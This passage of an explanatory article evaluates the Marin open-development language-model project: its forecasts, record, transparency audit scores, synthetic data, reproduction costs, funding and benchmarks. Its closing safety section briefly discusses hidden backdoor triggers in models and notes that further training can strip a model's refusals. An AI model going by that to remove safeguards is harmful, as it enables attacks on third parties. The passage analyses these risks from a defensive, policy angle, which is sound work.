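That test is weaker because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run, which is why Open Athena called the forecast a "lower bound on performance". The team later updated the data mixture, changed how the processors exchange tokens, and extended the length of text the model reads at once from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Some changes were planned from the start, when the team set aside about 20 percent of the tokens for a later phase with different data. If the model beats the forecast, the scaling law could have been too pessimistic, or the team could have made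 good changes. Matching a forecast for a fixed plan would be stronger evidence that the team can predict a run of this size. A miss would be more informative, since the improvements should have made the target easier to reach.

The forecasts have also influenced the designs. Dial says a forecast means something only if the team launches an architecture it trusts to scale predictably, and the good results from the two earlier runs made the team reluctant to change the design used in those runs. Marin's record therefore shows how well the team can predict results for models similar to those it has already trained, but less about how well it would predict them for an unfamiliar model.

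### How complete is the record?

In the description of its code, Marin promises to record every step from raw data to finished model, including failed experiments. Readers can confirm that the record includes many failures, but not that it includes all of them, because an unlogged experiment would leave no trace. The record also leaves out private conversations, including some of the advice that persuaded the team to tolerate the spikes in Marin 32B. The public has only the team's brief summary of that advice.

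Marin's index of experiments is a good place to start, but it isn't a reliable basis for calculating how often the experiments fail. A script gathers the entries, and a person then curates them. The index leaves out experiments that have neither a run nor a report. Many entries have no stated conclusion, and one has a note that it "seems like a loose end".

Marin also publishes a language model's summary of its GitHub issues, with a justified warning not to trust it without verification. The summary lists issue 621 as both closed in April 2025 and still open. It also reports no clear difference between the ways of extracting text from web pages compared in issue 246, but according to the curated index, keeping some of the formatting helps.

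The retrospectives are much better, though the team wrote them after the fact. The team warns that the one on the 8B model may contain minor inaccuracies, and it does. It describes the same increase in batch size, the amount of text processed per step, as 50 percent in one place and as a tripling in another. The tripling must be right, because the figures given are about 4 million and 12 million tokens. The two accounts of Marin 32B also differ on how quickly the loss recovered after the switch to QK-Norm. The figure is 6.5 billion tokens in the June report and 10 billion in the retrospective. Neither discrepancy affects the main story, and readers can use the run's public measurements to settle such questions.

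The team suggests starting a search of the record with mumwelt, a command-line tool for asking questions about Marin's accumulated material. For post-training, the map of Snowball's variants is probably more useful, because it shows the dead ends as well as the path that led to the release. Feuer counts 15 connections along that path, some of which merge several models into one. The team judged each generation better overall than the last, but most of the models got worse on at least some benchmarks.

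## Does open development go further than open weights, and where does it fall short?

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 and reported that about half its training text was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual. Meta didn't name the collections behind these figures, although its report on the first Llama model had listed seven sources with a percentage for each. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, use Llama to show that a developer's later releases can disclose less than its earlier ones. For Marin 32B, readers can look up the share of every dataset in each phase of training and read the code that mixed them.

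Other projects had released this much before Marin. EleutherAI published Pythia, a family of models in several sizes, in 2023. According to *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026), researchers have used Pythia's shared recipe and its checkpoints from different points in training to study how models memorize information. LLM360 also released Amber in 2023, with its training data and other development materials. Ai2 has released data, code and checkpoints for OLMo since 2024.

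Ai2 is still developing OLMo. In November 2025 it announced new models in *Olmo 3*, together with what it calls the entire model flow, which lets users trace a model back to its training data. Olmo 3.1 followed in December. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which Wiggers describes as a way to study language models with modest computing power. Marin's 535B model has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest of them.

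Marin's main addition is publishing its work earlier. Ai2 announced Olmo 3 with its materials once the models were ready, whereas Marin published the design, data and predicted score of its 535B model before training finished, so readers could object to them. During the Marin 32B run, Luca Soldaini, one of OLMo's developers, suggested OLMo's rule for skipping large updates. The rule didn't stop the loss spikes, so this is evidence that outsiders can influence a run, but not that they have rescued one. Publishing forecasts in advance is also valuable, because a team that reports only its final score can always say it expected about that result.

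### An audit of 41 releases

In an October 2026 paper, Islam and Zaman audited what developers disclose about pretraining. They checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against 24 yes-or-no criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader scorecard for AI developers. Seven criteria are about how the developer acquired its data, three about how it processed the data, and five about the data's size, makeup and availability. Four cover computing power, and three cover training methods and code. The last two are whether the model derives from another model and how far the training data overlaps with the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 drafted the scores, and both authors checked them. Percy Liang, Marin's co-founder, is an author of the index but not of the audit.

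| Model | Year | Score out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT | 2023 | 18 |
| Pythia | 2023 | 17 |
| LLM360 Amber | 2023 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 | 2024, 2025 | 17 each |
| Marin 8B and Marin 32B | 2025 | 16 each |
| OLMo 1 | 2024 | 15 |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 1 |

The 14 open-source entries averaged 16.07 points and all scored at least 14, while the 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 and none scored above 10. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because a model that releases its code and data is classed as open-source and also earns points for those releases. Marin scored close to the open-source average.

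Both Marin models lost the same eight points. By the audit's standards, Marin did not adequately disclose:

- its five largest public data sources
- the name and opt-out rules of any web crawler
- the languages in the data
- the subjects in the data
- a named outside party with access to the data
- the computing power used
- the training time
- the overlap between the training data and every test it reported

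Most of the points Marin missed went to few or no entries. No entry got credit for outside access or test overlap, and at most three got credit for each of crawlers, languages, subjects, computing power and training time. The exception is the list of public sources, which eight of the other twelve open-source entries provided. Denying Marin that point seems harsh, since it publishes every dataset's percentage, though readers have to combine several phases to get totals. The point for outside access requires the developer to name someone, so a project can miss it even if it lets everybody download the data. But four of Marin's five points for data acquisition are about licensed data and data from users of the developer's products, and a project can earn those by stating that it uses no such data.

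The audit supports Marin's claim to be open source, but it can't show whether open development works. Islam and Zaman scored what was available when they looked, so a project that published everything a year after training would score as well as one that published it live. None of the 24 criteria covers failed experiments, forecasts or outside participation, and the criterion for code doesn't require the released code to match what the developer ran. The audit also leaves out post-training and Marin's newer models.

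### Text written by other models

Marin 32B was trained partly on text that other models generated. Two portions of Nemotron-CC, a large web collection from Nvidia, are labeled "synth", for synthetic. Together they made up 30.4 percent of the main pretraining mix (24.7 and 5.7 percent) and about 21 percent of the final cooldown. That is roughly 1.9 trillion of the 6.4 trillion tokens in the whole run.

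Marin's retrospective does not name the models that wrote this text. A reader would have to look them up in Nvidia's documentation and then check the documentation from each model's maker, which may contain little about training data. Marin's record clearly shows which datasets the team used and in what proportions, but little beyond that.

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, an AI system that searches a model's papers, dataset pages and code for the models and datasets it depends on, then repeats the search for each of those. The researchers applied it to four well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, Ai2's DR Tulu and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. ModSleuth found 1,060 verified dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps, while the best general-purpose AI system they tried found 314. For each release, at least three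 quarters of the links led outside the developer's own organization. These figures are minimums, because ModSleuth can find only what somebody has disclosed.

Adhikesaven and colleagues did not trace Marin, but one of the chains they did trace also applies to it. SmolLM3 was trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages chosen by a classifier. That classifier was trained on ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Meta's license for Llama 3 forbids using the model's output to improve other language models, and Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether this use counts. Marin also used FineMath, for about 3 percent of the final cooldown of both its 8B and 32B models. Marin accepts datasets with broadly permissive licenses or explicit permission for model training, but checking a dataset's own license would not reveal conditions on the models used to build it.

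The newer models draw on many more sources. Held counts 152 datasets in the team's catalog. Most of the text comes from Ai2, Nvidia, Hugging Face and a European Union language project. The catalog records where the team got each dataset and, where possible, the exact version. These records make a ModSleuth-style audit of Marin feasible. The audit would probably find some dependencies that the team doesn't know about, since Adhikesaven and colleagues found some in the other releases that the developers hadn't known about.

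Tracing every dataset back to its origins is impractical, so any project has to accept some data without a full history. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort at the University of Waterloo to build search models from public materials alone. The team accepts a well-known public dataset as a starting point, but not a downloaded model whose training data is private. They reason that people can read and remove individual documents in a dataset, but can't do the same with a model's parameters. The same defense applies to Marin's use of Nemotron-CC, because a reader who distrusts the synthetic text can at least examine it and train a model without it.

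### What it would cost to check a result

Anyone with a web browser can look up Marin 32B's data mixture, settings and loss at each step. Rerunning the training means executing the same code on the same data, which requires a large cluster. The result is reproduced only if the rerun produces a similar one. Lin and colleagues expect comparable benchmark scores but not identical parameters, because small differences in hardware and software can change the parameters. They treat openness and reproducibility as independent. For example, a company could share its code and data with another company under a confidentiality agreement, and the second company could reproduce a result that remains closed to everyone else.

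An exact rerun of Marin 32B would be awkward even with free hardware. During the original run, the team changed the batch size twice because the available machines changed, and it accidentally left a safeguard off for a period. Anyone repeating the run would have to copy these quirks or fix them and test a somewhat different recipe.

Some of the data may also have disappeared. Marin downloads datasets from their creators and does not post its own copies, so that the creators can withdraw material. One source, a code collection called Stack v3, regularly removes files whose authors opt out. Held acknowledges that this makes exact reproduction impossible and considers it a necessary tradeoff.

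Rerunning Marin 32B's training would cost roughly $2.6 million, at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the original run needed about 6 × 32 billion × 6.4 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 processor can do about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, around 40 percent of its maximum speed, so a rerun would take about 860,000 processor-hours.

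Ai2's experience suggests that this is about right. Lin and colleagues cite about 56 days on 1,024 H100s for Olmo 3 Think 32B, a model of the same size trained on a similar amount of text. That is 1.4 million processor-hours, including post-training and evaluation. Marin's 535B model would use about 1.5 million hours if it ran on 768 newer processors for 80 days. At $5 an hour, that would cost around $7 million. These figures leave out staff, storage, failed attempts and the small runs needed to choose the settings.

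Nobody outside Marin appears to have retrained one of its large models from scratch, which is unsurprising at these prices. A partial check would be much cheaper: repeating 1,000 of the 192,000 steps behind Marin 32B's final model, starting from a saved checkpoint, would cost about $13,000 on the same assumptions. Open-1B, a project the company Gensyn announced in September 2026, has released a framework for replaying individual training steps this way. Lin and colleagues do not count Open-1B as fully open because it relies on a software library that Gensyn has not released.

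Outsiders have made some use of Marin's written record. Islam and Zaman normally audited only models with a formal technical report, but they accepted Marin's retrospectives as equivalent. Evidence of scientific use is stronger for older projects. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* names researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks as some of the heaviest users of Ai2's Olmo models.

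### Project Greenhouse and the dependence on donors

Lin and colleagues praise Marin's vision and call their own project, Greenhouse, complementary to it. They chose a different path because they object to Marin's scale, not because they think it is too closed. Marin aims for frontier models, which require a large central cluster, while Greenhouse aims only at models that search for information and judge what they find. Its first product is a reranker, a model of about 3 billion parameters that sorts search results by relevance. Other groups can reproduce most of the individual experiments with one or two processors, so they can also test changes to the data or the recipe.

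That is an advantage over Marin, because outsiders can only watch Marin's largest runs. Marin does not appear to have replied, but Open Athena's case for building models near the frontier is an indirect answer. Marin's small experiments also fit on modest hardware, so the difference is greatest for the large models, which get the most attention.

Lin and colleagues also distinguish openness from sovereignty, by which they mean control over what a project depends on. Marin is very open but has little control over its hardware. The founders chose 8 billion parameters for their first model largely because that was what their reserved machines could train. Marin 32B began on four groups of Google's chips, dropped to three when spare capacity ran short, and then moved to an older type of chip that Google could reserve for it. The 535B run depended on a single gift from the Huang foundation. Even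 if a donor never interferes with the research, the size and timing of the gift determine what the team can train.

An Interconnects article predicts that this problem will get worse. It argues that rising costs have already begun to push nonprofits out of training frontier models. It also predicts that a consortium of companies will eventually pay for a shared set of open models, an idea that took shape in a conversation with Liang. A consortium would make the team less dependent on any one donor, though the companies might want a say in what the team trains and publishes.

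### How good are the models?

At release, Marin 8B slightly outperformed Llama 3.1 8B, averaging 66.6 across the 19 benchmarks to Llama's 65.3. The Marin team warns that many test questions appear in public training data, including Marin's own, and that Llama's data has the same problem. After post-training, Marin's model was slightly behind Meta's, with an average of 46.2 against 46.8, once the team excluded two tests on which strict formatting rules had badly hurt some models' scores. Ai2's fine-tuned version of Llama scored 51.9.

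Marin 32B averaged 65.2, against 63.2 for OLMo 2 32B, and did better on 14 of 19 benchmarks. The Marin team called OLMo 2 the previous best open-source base model, but Ai2 released Olmo 3 less than a month later. Among open-weight models, Marin 32B was level with Google's Gemma 3 27B and about three points behind Qwen 2.5 32B. It did poorly in mathematics, scoring 15.3 on the MATH benchmark, while Qwen scored 36.3 and a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model scored 68.3.

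Snowball, from October 2026, is a better guide to where Marin stands now. The team estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer puts it level with OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which came out in August 2025. Snowball's average rank across the team's benchmarks was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93, where lower is better, but on this test a gap smaller than 4.14 could easily be chance. When the team adjusts for computing power, Snowball has the best average rank in the comparison, though not by a significant margin, and Feuer calls the method immature. Snowball's base model also beat Marin 32B with a tenth of the computation.

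Someone studying how a skill develops during training might still prefer a somewhat weaker model with a full history to a stronger one without it. But if a behavior appears only in the most capable models, researchers can't use Marin's record to explain how it arises.

### Safety and misuse

Publishing so much could improve safety because outsiders can look for problems the developers missed. Lin and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Users of an open-weight model can test it for backdoors, but passing the tests doesn't prove that it has none. If the training data is also public, they can look for documents that might have caused one. Open development also lets them report a problem before training ends.

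The main objection to openness is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government restricted their use by foreign nationals. Fable 5 also passed some requests about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model. Lin and colleagues cite these events in favor of openness, because they see such controls as a risk for organizations that rely on somebody else's model. But a company can impose these controls only because it runs the model itself, whereas someone who downloads a model can leave the filter out.

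Safety training offers limited protection after release, because users can train the model further. A research team recently did this for a good purpose, changing the values of Alibaba's Qwen models before building on them. Someone else could use the same kind of training to make a model stop refusing to help with an attack. Published methods are as hard to take back as weights, and Marin publishes unusually detailed ones, including the mistakes to avoid.

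For now, Marin probably adds little to this danger. Someone who wants to misuse a model can already download one stronger than Snowball, and adapting it would cost far less than the millions of dollars needed to follow Marin's recipe. This argument holds only while Marin lags behind those stronger models, and the project is trying to catch up.

Marin does not appear to have published a policy on misuse, such as a capability threshold above which it would withhold a model's weights. A conventional laboratory can test a finished model for dangerous abilities and then decide what to release. Marin could still withhold the weights at that point, but the data, code and training measurements would already be public. An effective policy would have to cover decisions made before training begins, such as whether to exclude text about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks from the training data.
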